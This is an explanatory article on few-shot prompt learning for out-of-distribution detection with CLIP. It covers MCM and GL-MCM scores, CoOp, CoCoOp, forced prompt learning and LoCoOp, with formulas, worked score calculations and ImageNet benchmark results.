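# Few-shot prompt learning for out-of-distribution detection with CLIP

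## The task: refusing unfamiliar images with CLIP and a few labelled examples

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognizing that an input belongs to none of the categories a classifier has to tell apart. Most image classifiers have no way to decline, so a classifier of bird species will return a bird species even for a photograph of a tree. An OOD detector gives each image a score and compares the score with a threshold. The system classifies images above the threshold and refuses the rest or hands them to a person.

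Few-shot prompt learning is one way to build such a detector. It uses CLIP, a publicly available model that compares images with short texts, without changing the model itself. Training adjusts only a few vectors that stand in for words in the text input, using one to sixteen labelled photographs per class. Two groups proposed few-shot OOD detection with CLIP in June 2023. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, a survey by Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), describes it as the most active area of CLIP-based OOD research since then.

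### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. It consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length (a text embedding). The match between the two is their cosine similarity,

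$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs and computes all N × N similarities between images and texts. Minimizing the loss raises the similarities of the N genuine pairs and lowers the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so the encoders had to match each image to its own text among 32,768 candidates.

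Classification then needs no further training. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder embeds the resulting sentences, and the image is assigned the class whose text embedding is most similar to its own vector. This use is called zero-shot because it requires class names but no example images from the task. The template is a prompt, and its wording affects accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the template above raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over bare class names, and averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5 points. Bare names do worse partly because some are ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for the construction crane and the bird.

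Radford and colleagues point out that this procedure amounts to a linear classifier in which each class's weight vector is the embedding that the text encoder produces for that class. Prompt learning depends on this, because changing the prompt changes the classifier without changing any of CLIP's parameters.

### The label list decides what is unfamiliar

The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is older than CLIP and originally meant that an image came from a different distribution than the training data. CLIP's training data cover so much of what people photograph that hardly any ordinary picture would be OOD in this sense. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) therefore tied the definition to the task. An image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the classes the user has listed and OOD if it belongs to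 none of them, regardless of what was in CLIP's pre-training data.

Suppose a user's list consists of car models and the image is a photograph of a cat. CLIP's training data almost certainly included thousands of cats, and the model would easily recognise this one if "cat" were on the list. Because it isn't, the photograph is OOD and should be refused. If the user switches to a list of pet breeds, the same photograph becomes ID and photographs of cars become OOD, even though CLIP's weights haven't changed. The detector therefore has to measure how badly an image fits a particular list, not whether CLIP can recognise it.

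A pencil drawing of a listed car is ID under this definition because it shows a listed class, even if it resembles none of the user's photographs. The change of style is a covariate shift, and a good detector should accept the drawing.

### Maximum concept matching

CLIP always has a best-matching class, so refusal requires some measure of how good the best match is. Ming and colleagues proposed maximum concept matching (MCM), which is the largest softmax probability over the class texts:

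$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_{m}\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(f,g_m)/\tau)}{\sum_{m'=1}^{M}\exp(\text{sim}(f,g_{m'})/\tau)}.$$

Here f is the global feature, the single vector that the image encoder produces for the whole image, and g_m is the text embedding of class m. M is the number of classes, and τ is a temperature, which Ming and colleagues set to 1.

Suppose the list holds three car models and an image has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.18 to their texts. The exponentials are 1.350, 1.221 and 1.197, which sum to 3.768, so the score is 1.350 / 3.768, or about 0.36. An image that matched all three equally well would score 0.333, only 0.025 less than this fairly clear match. The detector only needs ID images to score higher than OOD images, so the absolute size of the score doesn't matter.

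MCM applies a softmax instead of using the largest similarity directly because the softmax score depends on how far the best class leads the others. A second image with similarities of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.29 has the same largest similarity as the first image, but its MCM score is 0.336. Ming and colleagues observed that OOD images tend to have nearly the same similarity to every class text, while ID images have one class that stands out. They also proved that softmax at a high enough temperature accepts no more OOD images than the raw maximum does, provided that an OOD image's second-highest similarity never exceeds the average for the non-winning classes by more than a small margin. For a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they estimated that the temperature must be at least 0.65, so τ = 1 is high enough.

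The score depends strongly on the temperature. CLIP classification commonly uses 0.01, and at that setting an image with similarities of 0.22, 0.20 and 0.19 would score 0.84, even though those similarities hardly distinguish the three cars. At temperature 1 the same image scores 0.339, which is appropriately close to the floor of 1/3.

### Thresholds, FPR95 and AUROC

Turning a score into a detector requires a threshold, usually set so that 95% of ID images pass. FPR95, the false positive rate at that threshold, is the share of OOD images that also pass, so lower is better.

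For example, a test set might contain twenty photographs of listed cars and five of other things. One car scores 0.337, another 0.345, and the remaining eighteen score 0.352 or more. The five OOD images score 0.334, 0.336, 0.339, 0.341 and 0.348. A threshold of 0.345 accepts nineteen of the twenty cars (95%). It also accepts one of the five OOD images, so FPR95 is 20%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores above a randomly chosen OOD image, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The example's 20 ID images and 5 OOD images form 100 pairs. The eighteen high-scoring cars score above all five OOD images, which accounts for 90 pairs. The car at 0.345 scores above four OOD images, and the car at 0.337 scores above two. The ID image therefore scores higher in 96 of the 100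 pairs, giving an AUROC of 96%.

If the second-weakest car's score drops from 0.345 to 0.338, the threshold has to drop with it, three OOD images get through, and FPR95 rises to 60%. AUROC falls only to 94%. FPR95 depends heavily on the few ID images that the detector finds hardest, while AUROC averages over all the images, and in published results the two often change by very different amounts.

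On the full ImageNet list, Ming and colleagues found that the softmax lowered the average FPR95 from 69.08% for the largest raw similarity to 42.74% for MCM. It made little difference on easy lists such as car models, where both versions accepted fewer than 0.1% of OOD images.

### Adding the patches: GL-MCM

CLIP's last attention layer takes a weighted average of vectors from every region of the image, and a linear projection then maps this average into the space shared with text to give the global feature. The weights do not depend on the user's label list. If "stretcher" is on the list and a photograph shows a stretcher surrounded by people, much of the average may describe the people, and MCM may refuse the image even though it contains a listed object.

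*GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by skipping the averaging, an idea taken from earlier work on image segmentation. Since the projection is linear, projecting each region first and averaging afterwards gives the same global feature. Without the averaging, each region keeps its own local feature, which can be compared with the class texts just as the global feature can, with no training. ViT-B/16, the vision transformer used as the image encoder in most of this research, divides each image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, so it produces 196 local features alongside the global one.

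The GL-MCM score adds the best match found at any single patch:

$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}}(x)=S_{\text{MCM}}(x)+\lambda\,\max_{m,i}\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(f_i,g_m)/\tau)}{\sum_{m'=1}^{M}\exp(\text{sim}(f_i,g_{m'})/\tau)},$$

where f_i is the local feature of patch i and λ sets the weight of the local part. Most of the prompt-learning literature follows the plain sum, λ = 1. On ImageNet the GL-MCM paper in its later version uses λ = 0.5, because ImageNet photographs mostly centre on one object.

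The local term alone is a poor detector, with an average FPR95 of 73.59% on ImageNet. An object that fills the frame spreads over many patches, and one patch may not show enough of it. In two ID examples from Miyai and colleagues, MCM wrongly refuses a cradle that takes up a small part of the scene, the local score wrongly refuses a jacamar (a tropical bird) that appears large, and the sum of the two scores accepts both. They also built a test from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, in which every ID photograph shows objects of one listed class next to something unlisted. On this test, GL-MCM cut FPR95 from 73.96% to 62.21%, which is still poor.

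Temperature matters here as well. Lowering τ to 0.01 raised GL-MCM's FPR95 on ImageNet from 35.25% to 50.72%.

### The standard test

Nearly every method in this field reports results on the same benchmark. The ID classes are the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, and the ID test images are its 50,000 validation photographs. The OOD images come from four other collections, restricted to categories that do not overlap with ImageNet's:

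- iNaturalist, with 10,000 photographs of plants from 110 classes
- SUN, with 10,000 photographs of scenes from 50 classes
- Places, another scene collection, also with 10,000 photographs from 50 classes
- Textures, with 5,640 close-ups of surfaces in 47 categories

*LoCoOp* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced one of the first two few-shot methods, set the training protocol. A method may train on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled ImageNet images per class, or 1,000 to 16,000 in all, but not on any OOD images. Results are averages over three runs.

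Their paper also supplies the zero-shot starting points against which later work measures its gains. They reran both scores with ViT-B/16, temperature 1 and equal weights:

| OOD set | MCM: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | GL-MCM: FPR95 / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.94 / 94.61 | 15.18 / 96.71 |
| SUN | 37.67 / 92.56 | 30.42 / 93.09 |
| Places | 44.76 / 89.76 | 38.85 / 89.90 |
| Textures | 57.91 / 86.10 | 57.93 / 83.63 |
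| Average | 42.82 / 90.76 | 35.47 / 90.83 |

(The four GL-MCM values for FPR95 actually average 35.60; 35.47 is the figure in the paper.)

A detector that keeps 47,500 of the 50,000 ImageNet photographs also accepts about 43% of the OOD images with MCM and about 35% with GL-MCM. The local term halves FPR95 on iNaturalist, but on Textures it leaves FPR95 unchanged and worsens AUROC. On average, it lowers FPR95 by seven points and barely improves AUROC. The later GL-MCM paper gives the local term half weight and reports an FPR95 of 35.25 and an AUROC of 91.51, so a fair comparison between two methods requires checking which weight each one used.

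Much of the difficulty comes from the length of the label list. Ming and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 0.33% with 10 ImageNet classes, 2.60% with 20, 32.58% with 100 and 42.74% with all 1,000, using the same four OOD collections each time. With more labels, an ID image's best match stands out less from the rest.

In another respect, the benchmark is lenient. Miyai and colleagues warn in their survey that its ID and OOD classes are far apart in meaning, which may make them easy to tell apart. Harder tests split ImageNet into listed and unlisted classes, so a detector might have to accept dogs and refuse wolves. These near-OOD images are closer to what a deployed system would get wrong, and a gain on the four standard collections does not guarantee a gain on them.

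### Between class names and full training

By 2023, the two established ways to use CLIP for this task were the zero-shot method above and fine-tuning on the whole ImageNet training set, roughly 1.28 million labelled images. In *LoCoOp*, Miyai and colleagues argued that both had limitations. Zero-shot detection doesn't adapt to the user's own images, which may differ from those CLIP was pre-trained on. Full fine-tuning takes a lot of computation and may damage the broad representations that made CLIP attractive.

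The figures support the first half of that complaint about fine-tuning better than the second. The four fully trained detectors in the *LoCoOp* comparison reach nearly 80% ID accuracy (the share of ID test images assigned to the correct class), against 67% for zero-shot CLIP. Their average FPR95 ranges from 37.93% to 50.20%, which is worse than zero-shot GL-MCM in every case, though two of them have a slightly better AUROC. Training on a great deal of labelled data therefore improved classification but led to little or no improvement in refusal.

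It is less clear whether damaged representations are the reason. Ming and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of CLIP's frozen image features, which leaves the features unchanged. They got an FPR95 of 59.89%, much worse than MCM, when they used the classifier's largest softmax probability as the score. With the energy score, which is computed from the classifier's raw outputs before the softmax, the same kind of classifier reached an FPR95 of 35.92% and an AUROC of 92.26%, both better than MCM. At least part of the apparent harm from training therefore comes from the choice of score.

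A few labelled images per class are easy to collect, but they may not improve on CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. Radford and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP's features and found that the classifiers needed four images per class to match zero-shot CLIP's average accuracy over 20 datasets. On ImageNet, they needed sixteen. The researchers explained that a class name specifies the concept directly, whereas a photograph shows many things, any of which the label could refer to. For example, a picture labelled "dog" usually also shows something else, such as grass or a sofa.

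They suggested looking for better ways to combine the two sources of information. Prompt learning is one such way. It keeps the class name in the text and uses the examples to adjust only the context vectors, the trainable vectors that replace the words around the class name. CoOp had already done this for ordinary classification. LoCoOp applied it to OOD detection, using the grass and the sofa as training examples of what to refuse.

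## Learning prompts from the known classes alone

CoOp (Context Optimization) learns a prompt only from labelled images of the listed classes. Because its training set contains no examples of what to refuse, any improvement in refusal must be a by-product of learning to classify. How much refusal improves depends on the label list, the number of training images and especially the score, and researchers disagree about what limits the improvement.

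### How CoOp trains a prompt

*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proposed CoOp to replace hand-written prompts, which are slow to write and whose effects are hard to predict. For example, on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs in about 100 classes, adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than five points.

CLIP's text encoder first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a vector of 512 numbers. A transformer then processes the sequence of vectors and produces the text embedding. Nothing requires the input vectors to correspond to real words, so CoOp's N context vectors can take any values. The prompt for class m consists of these vectors followed by the class name:

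$$t_m=[v_1,v_2,\dots,v_N,c_m].$$

Here c_m stands for the word vectors of the m-th class name, which training leaves unchanged. All classes share the same context, so with N = 16, the usual setting in the CoOp paper, training adjusts 16 × 512 = 8,192 numbers regardless of how many classes there are. Zhou and colleagues also tested a version with separate context vectors for each class, which requires about 8.2 million numbers on ImageNet. It worked better for some fine-grained sets of classes, such as car and aircraft models, but mostly worse with fewer than eight images per class.

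The context vectors can start as random vectors or as the word vectors of "a photo of a". With four context vectors, both gave the same average accuracy, 72.65%. At each step, the text encoder embeds the prompts of all M classes, and the image encoder computes the global feature f of a training image. The softmax from the MCM formula, with g_m now the embedding of prompt t_m, then turns the similarities into class probabilities p_m. CoOp trains at CLIP's own temperature of about 0.01, much lower than MCM's. The loss is the cross-entropy, −log p for the correct class, which is near zero when p is near 1. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the text encoder to the context vectors, and only these vectors change.

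### What the gradient can and cannot change

Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, work out the gradient at the level of the text embeddings. If all vectors have length 1, the direction that lowers the loss fastest for class m is

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g_m}=\frac{\delta_m-p_m}{\tau}\,\bigl(f-\text{sim}(f,g_m)\,g_m\bigr),$$

where δ_m is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The bracket is the part of the image feature that points in a different direction from the text embedding. The correct class's embedding moves towards the image, and every other class's embedding moves away from it.

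Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.6 and one wrong class has 0.3. The correct class's embedding moves towards the image with a weight of 0.4, and the wrong class's embedding moves away with a weight of 0.3. Once the correct class reaches 0.99, its weight is 0.01, so the image hardly affects training.

CoOp can't move each class's text embedding freely in these directions, because all classes share one learned context. Each update to that context shifts every class's embedding at once, so the result is a compromise among them. The image features stay fixed, so if CLIP gives a listed car and an unlisted van nearly the same feature, every prompt will score the two nearly alike.

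Zhou and colleagues' experiments support accepting this limit. With a ResNet-50 image encoder (a convolutional network), zero-shot CLIP classified 58.18% of ImageNet's test images correctly. Training the image encoder on 16 images per class cut accuracy to 18.28%. With the same number of training images, CoOp reached 62.95%, while adding a single trainable vector to the text encoder's output gave 60.93%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the gradient through the text encoder supplies useful information that a correction at the output lacks.

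### CoCoOp: a different prompt for every image

CoOp's learned context transfers poorly to classes outside its training set. To deal with this, the same group proposed CoCoOp, or Conditional Context Optimization, in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022). CoCoOp adds a small network that takes the image's feature as input and produces a vector π(x). It then adds this vector to every context vector:

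$$v_n(x)=v_n+\pi(x).$$

Training adjusts the small network and the context vectors, while both CLIP encoders stay frozen. The prompt for "dog" differs slightly for each photograph.

CoCoOp is slow because it has to embed all 1,000 ImageNet classes again for each new image. With a fixed prompt, the text encoder can embed them once, and the results can be reused for every image. Miyai and colleagues measured 149 milliseconds per image for CoCoOp on an A100 graphics processor, against 2.59 milliseconds for a fixed prompt. Scoring the 85,640 images of the standard ImageNet test took 3.55 hours instead of 3.7 minutes. With 16 images per class, CoCoOp's FPR95 was 1.3 percentage points lower than CoOp's (35.53% against 36.83%).

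### The choice of score on smaller label lists

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, Ming and Li (2023) tested whether methods designed for classification also improve OOD detection. They trained on 16 images per class from five ID datasets: Caltech-101, Stanford-Cars, Food-101 (dishes), Oxford-Pets (cat and dog breeds) and ImageNet-1K. The OOD images came from the usual four collections.

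The study compared CoOp and CoCoOp with two adapters, which leave the prompt unchanged and work on image features. TipAdaptor needs no training. It stores the features of the labelled training images and adds a test image's similarity to them to its similarity to the class texts. TipAdaptorF works the same way but also trains the stored features.

For each method, Ming and Li computed the largest raw similarity to a class text, MCM, and the same softmax score at CLIP's default low temperature. (For the adapters, the similarities include the stored image features.) On Caltech-101, the average FPR95 was as follows:

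| Method | Raw similarity (%) | MCM (%) | Low-temperature softmax (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 37.96 | 15.28 | 17.88 |
| TipAdaptor | 13.86 | 6.19 | 16.15 |
| TipAdaptorF | 14.78 | 6.07 | 20.05 |
| CoOp | 8.35 | 6.41 | 26.66 |
| CoCoOp | 5.94 | 5.02 | 19.13 |

Ming and Li emphasize that CoCoOp lowers FPR95 from 37.96% to 5.94% with raw similarity. Switching zero-shot CLIP to MCM achieves more than half of that improvement without any training, lowering FPR95 to 15.28%. When both models use MCM, CoCoOp's gain is about ten points, which is still large.

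TipAdaptor reaches 6.19% without any training, slightly better than CoOp. Much of the benefit on this dataset seems to come from having labelled images, whether or not the method uses them to learn prompts.

With the low-temperature softmax used for classification, the conclusion about CoOp reverses, and prompt learning appears to make out-of-distribution detection worse. CoOp's FPR95 is nearly nine points worse than zero-shot CLIP's, even though its accuracy on Caltech-101 rose from 92.90% to 95.30%.

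On Pets and Cars, training could barely improve out-of-distribution detection because zero-shot CLIP with raw similarity already had an FPR95 of 0.07% on both. CoOp reached 0.02% on Cars and 0.11% on Pets, differences of a few images in ten thousand. Training still helped classification a great deal on Cars, where CoOp raised accuracy from 65.27% to 78.50%, because telling car models apart is harder than telling a car from a meadow.

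Ming and Li recommend MCM as the most consistent choice after fine-tuning. The evidence supports this well for varied label lists, but on Pets and Food, raw similarity gave lower FPR95 for every method, mostly by less than three points. With a ResNet-50 encoder, raw similarity also beat MCM for CoOp on Caltech-101, with an FPR95 of 12.65% compared with 14.67%.

### ImageNet and the number of training images

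On the full ImageNet list, which is harder, CoOp reached an average FPR95 of 37.74% with MCM in Ming and Li's tests, 7.44 points lower than with raw similarity. Zero-shot MCM with ViT-L/14, a much larger CLIP image encoder, has an FPR95 of 38.17%, so training the smaller model's prompt had roughly the same effect as switching to the larger model.

MCM was also the best of the three scores on two additional OOD collections. On OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs, its FPR95 was 36.68%, against 39.18% for raw similarity. The margin was larger on ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers, but MCM still accepted 61.50% of them, against 70.75% for raw similarity.

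These results all use 16 images per class. Miyai and colleagues also trained CoOp with fewer:

| Images per class | CoOp with MCM: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | CoOp with GL-MCM: FPR95 / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 42.82 / 90.76 | 35.47 / 90.83 |
| 1 | 44.81 / 90.03 | 36.58 / 90.25 |
| 2 | 41.85 / 90.46 | 36.91 / 90.14 |
| 4 | 40.39 / 90.92 | 33.82 / 90.98 |
| 8 | 38.52 / 91.29 | 31.80 / 91.47 |
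| 16 | 36.83 / 91.93 | 30.67 / 91.82 |

With one image per class, CoOp detects out-of-distribution images less well than the zero-shot baseline, which uses no training images. Its classification accuracy is also slightly lower (66.23% versus 67.01%), so one image per class is apparently too few to train even this small number of parameters reliably. CoOp needs four images per class to beat the baseline on both metrics with both scores.

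The 16-shot gain looks solid, because three groups trained CoOp separately and got an FPR95 between 36.8% and 37.9% with MCM. The one-shot loss is less certain. *FA* (Lu, Lai and colleagues, ICCV 2025) ran CoOp four times with one image per class and reports an average of 44.24%, with a standard deviation of 1.39 points, compared with 42.63% for its zero-shot baseline. On the plant photographs of iNaturalist, the standard deviation was 9.39 points, so the choice of training images or the random start can matter more than the method.

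### Does the class text absorb the scenery?

Training CoOp on sixteen images per class lowers FPR95 by about six points, but it still accepts more than a third of the OOD images. Miyai and colleagues suggest that this is because training brings the "dog" text closer to the whole of each dog photograph, including any grass in it. A picture of an empty lawn would then match "dog" too well, and the detector would accept it.

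The argument's first claim, that the global feature describes the surroundings as well as the object, is well established and was the reason GL-MCM added local features. The argument is also right that cross-entropy pushes the correct text towards this feature. The gradient formula contains f as a whole and does not separate the dog from the grass.

It is less certain that this push creates a lasting association between "dog" and grass. The softmax depends only on differences between similarities. If all 1,000 class texts moved equally towards grass, a lawn would become more similar to every one of them, but neither the training loss nor MCM would change. The explanation therefore requires that the "dog" text moves further towards grass than most other texts do.

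Training with cross-entropy could make the text feature for "dog" more similar to patches of grass if grass helps to tell dogs from other classes. But CoOp shares its context vectors across all classes, so they would have to strengthen whatever links between class names and typical surroundings the text encoder already contains. This is a conjecture, which could be tested directly by measuring the similarity between each class text and patches of its usual scenery before and after training.

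The results for individual OOD collections give mixed evidence. With 16 images per class and MCM, CoOp lowers FPR95 on ImageNet by 18.6 points for Textures, but only by 2.9 for iNaturalist, 1.7 for Places and 0.7 for SUN. Places and SUN consist of scenes, so we would expect this pattern if the prompts had absorbed scenery. But scenes might also be hard for another reason, such as containing objects from the ID list.

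On Caltech-101, by contrast, CoOp using raw similarity cut FPR95 from 32.03% to 5.53% on SUN and from 33.01% to 9.88% on Places. Ming and Li also measured the angle between each image's feature and the nearest class text. Training reduced this angle for ID images and increased it for OOD images, by a few degrees at most in both cases, so the class texts moved away from the OOD images on average.

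Zhou and colleagues' results on DOSCO-2k also count against a strong version of the explanation. The benchmark groups images by context, using a network trained to recognise places, and tests classifiers in contexts absent from training. If CoOp relied heavily on the scenery of its training images, it should do badly there. With ViT-B/16, its average accuracy over seven datasets was 73.3%, against 67.2% for zero-shot CLIP, and it also beat zero-shot CLIP on average with the other three image encoders. However, the benchmark tests only classification, and a prompt that recognises dogs in new places could still accept an image of an empty lawn as a known class.

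Inspecting the learned prompts hasn't settled the question. Zhou and colleagues looked up the real word nearest to each context vector. For Oxford-Pets they found "fluffy" and "paw" among many unrelated words, and they drew no firm conclusion.

Kamiya and colleagues analysed the finished text embeddings instead. They expressed each one as a weighted sum of the embeddings of 10,000 common caption words, with no negative weights and a penalty that set most weights to zero. They did this before and after CoOp training on 11 datasets, using a ResNet-50 encoder. On average, only 1.6 of the ten most heavily weighted words stayed in the top ten after training.

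The words that moved up don't look much like scenery. For ImageNet's "bridegroom" they included "curved", "squad" and "sedan", and for a Fiat convertible "poles" and "typewriter". These are selected examples, and Kamiya and colleagues warn that related words can replace one another in the sum even if the embedding hardly changes. An accurate reconstruction takes about 450 words, so ten of them leave out a great deal. The analysis also wasn't designed to detect a move towards scenery.

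The main evidence for the explanation is that a remedy based on it works. LoCoOp trains the class texts to match background patches poorly, which lowers the 16-shot FPR95 with MCM from 36.83% to 33.98%. Miyai and colleagues found a large benefit even when training used only about one patch per image. The patches may therefore help for reasons other than removing scenery from the texts, for example by training the model to make less confident predictions.

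### Forced prompt learning

Lu and colleagues argue that examples of unfamiliar content taken from training images can never cover everything a detector might encounter, and that a better description of the known classes is enough. Their method, forced prompt learning (FA), uses the same training images as CoOp but, unlike LoCoOp, no surrogate outliers.

FA starts with two identical copies of the prompt "a photo of a {label}". One copy stays frozen. Training adjusts the context vectors of the other, the forced prompt, so the number of trainable parameters is the same as in CoOp with four context vectors. For an image of class c, the loss is

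$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA}}=-\log\frac{\exp(s^f_c/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp(s^f_j/\tau)+K\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp(s^o_j/\tau)},$$

where s^f and s^o are the image's similarities to the forced and the original class texts. K is the forced coefficient. It sets how heavily the frozen texts count in the denominator, and Lu and colleagues use K = 3. With K = 0 the frozen texts drop out and the loss has the same form as CoOp's.

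CoOp's loss doesn't change when an image's similarity to every class text rises by the same amount, because the numerator and denominator grow in proportion. In FA, the same rise in similarity to the forced texts lowers the loss, because the frozen texts stay fixed. The forced texts therefore have to match ID images better than the original texts do, as well as tell the classes apart.

At test time, FA's version of MCM takes the largest exponential over both the forced and the frozen texts and divides it by the same kind of denominator as in the loss. The earlier image had similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.18 to three car models. With K = 3 and both prompts still identical, its score is 0.0895. If training raises all three forced similarities by 0.05, the score becomes 0.0929. An ordinary MCM score computed from the forced texts alone would stay at 0.36.

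FA also trains at a temperature of 1. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, so with 1,000 classes the correct class's share of the softmax denominator is always tiny. The pull towards a training image therefore never fades, whereas in CoOp it fades once the model is confident.

Lu and colleagues compared FA with their own runs of CoOp on ImageNet, averaging over four runs each:

| Images per class, score | CoOp FPR95 (%) | FA FPR95 (%) |
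|---|---|---|
| 1, MCM | 44.24 ± 1.39 | 31.37 ± 1.07 |
| 1, GL-MCM | 37.59 ± 0.34 | 27.81 ± 0.44 |
| 16, MCM | 37.89 ± 0.71 | 29.07 ± 1.11 |
| 16, GL-MCM | 31.81 ± 1.27 | 25.68 ± 0.58 |

The differences are several times the standard deviations, and FA improves on zero-shot MCM even with one image per class. In the same paper, FA has a lower average FPR95 than the methods that train on background patches.

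The frozen prompt has to be meaningful for this to work. With 16 images per class and MCM, replacing the frozen "a photo of a" with random vectors raised FPR95 from 29.07% to 40.81%, which is worse than CoOp. Starting the forced prompt from random vectors raised it only to 31.35%. Using separate context vectors for each class gave 34.69%. When Lu and colleagues trained with ordinary cross-entropy but kept FA's test-time score, FPR95 was 41.43%, so adding the frozen texts at test time doesn't produce the gain by itself. Varying K between 1 and 6 made little difference.

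These ablations show that training against a meaningful frozen reference helps. They are weaker evidence that the forced prompt contains a richer description of each class. Lu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cat described as slender, soft-furred and small-eared, but the learned vectors don't translate into such words. They also cite earlier work in which better classifiers were better at rejecting unknown classes. But with 16 images per class, FA's ImageNet accuracy is 71.02%, practically the same as CoOp's 70.99%, while its FPR95 is almost nine points lower, so the improvement in detection did not come from telling the known classes apart better.

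FA's loss could even encourage the absorption that Miyai and colleagues worry about. Scenery common to most ID photographs cancels out in CoOp's loss, but in FA's loss a forced text that matches this scenery gains an advantage over the frozen texts. If absorbed scenery were the main obstacle to rejecting OOD images, FA should do poorly on scenes, but its results there are mixed. It lowers CoOp's FPR95 on Places by eight points, from 41.91% to 33.77%. On SUN it improves FPR95 by only about one point with MCM and not at all with GL-MCM. Lu and colleagues attribute this to SUN photographs that show ImageNet classes. Such photographs would count against a detector that recognises those classes well, but absorbed scenery could also explain the result.

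FA's gain over CoOp is smaller on harder tests. Lu and colleagues used three OOD collections with fewer mislabelled images. With 16 images per class, FA's average FPR95 on these was 57.40%, against 62.03% for CoOp. All of the improvement came from ImageNet-O and NINCO, whose makers checked its images for ImageNet classes. On OpenImage-O, both methods had an FPR95 of about 38%.

The largest difference appeared when the ID data was EuroSAT, a set of low-resolution satellite images in ten classes. Zhou and colleagues had also found CoOp's largest accuracy gain, more than 45 points, on this dataset. With MCM as the detection score, CoOp had an FPR95 of 95.35% and an AUROC of 48.25%, slightly worse than chance. FA reduced FPR95 to 39.99% and raised AUROC to 90.63%.

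## Background patches as surrogate outliers

LoCoOp (Local regularized Context Optimization) trains the same context vectors as CoOp but adds a loss term that uses patches of the training images that don't seem to show the labelled object, such as the grass around a dog. These patches serve as surrogate outliers, so training treats them as OOD even though they come from ID images. The added term encourages each patch to match all class texts equally well. Miyai and colleagues designed it to keep the prompts from learning background features.

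### How CLIP yields a feature for each patch

LoCoOp uses the same local features as GL-MCM. Both take them from MaskCLIP, a method that Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021) proposed in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* for segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel.

The last attention layer computes a key k_i and a value v_i for every position i in the image. It also computes one query q for the image as a whole. Comparing the query with each key gives the weights a_i, and the output after the linear projection F is

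$$F\Bigl(\sum_i a_i v_i\Bigr)=\sum_i a_i F(v_i),\qquad a_i=\text{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_i}{C}\right),$$

where C is a constant. MaskCLIP drops the query and the keys and keeps F(v_i), the projected value of each position, as the local feature f_i.

The query comes from the average of all positions in CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, and from an extra vector that stands for the whole image in the vision transformer. The transformer also adds the layer's input to its output, so the equation describes only the attention part of the global feature there.

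A transformer's last layer also produces an ordinary output for each patch, but these outputs are poor substitutes. CLIP's pre-training used only the whole-image output, so the patch queries in this layer were never trained to produce useful outputs. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (Zohra, 2026) adds that attention in this layer spreads broadly over the image, which blurs the differences between patches.

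Zhou, Loy and Dai found that, with ViT-B/16, switching from the ordinary outputs to the projected values raised mean intersection over union from 9.0% to 21.7% on the segmentation benchmark PASCAL Context and from 4.3% to 12.5% on another, COCO Stuff. This metric divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class by the area the two cover together, then averages over classes.

These are large improvements, but the maps are still rough. *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023), which builds on MaskCLIP, describes MaskCLIP's outputs as noisy. A patch's value also isn't purely local, because earlier layers have mixed in information from across the image, so a patch of grass next to a dog may carry some trace of the dog. LoCoOp can tolerate some of this noise because it only has to check whether the photograph's correct class is a plausible label for each patch, not find the right label for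 the patch.

### The rank rule and the entropy loss

For each patch i, LoCoOp turns the similarities between f_i and the M class texts into probabilities with a softmax. It then ranks the classes from most to least probable. A patch of an image with correct class y counts as background if y ranks below K:

$$J=\{\,i:\ \text{rank}(p_i(y))>K\,\}.$$

For ImageNet, K = 200, so a patch counts as background only if at least 200 classes match it better than the correct class does. K is this large because ImageNet contains many similar classes, including more than a hundred dog breeds. A patch of a terrier's fur may match dozens of other breeds better than the right one, so with a much smaller K it would wrongly count as background.

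The added loss is the negative entropy of the patch probabilities. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background*, write it as an average over the background patches:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}=-\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{i\in J}H(p_i),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\log p_m.$$

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally probable and zero when one class has all the probability. Minimizing the negative entropy therefore flattens the probabilities. The total loss combines this term with CoOp's cross-entropy on the whole image:

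$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoOp}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}},\qquad \lambda=0.25.$$

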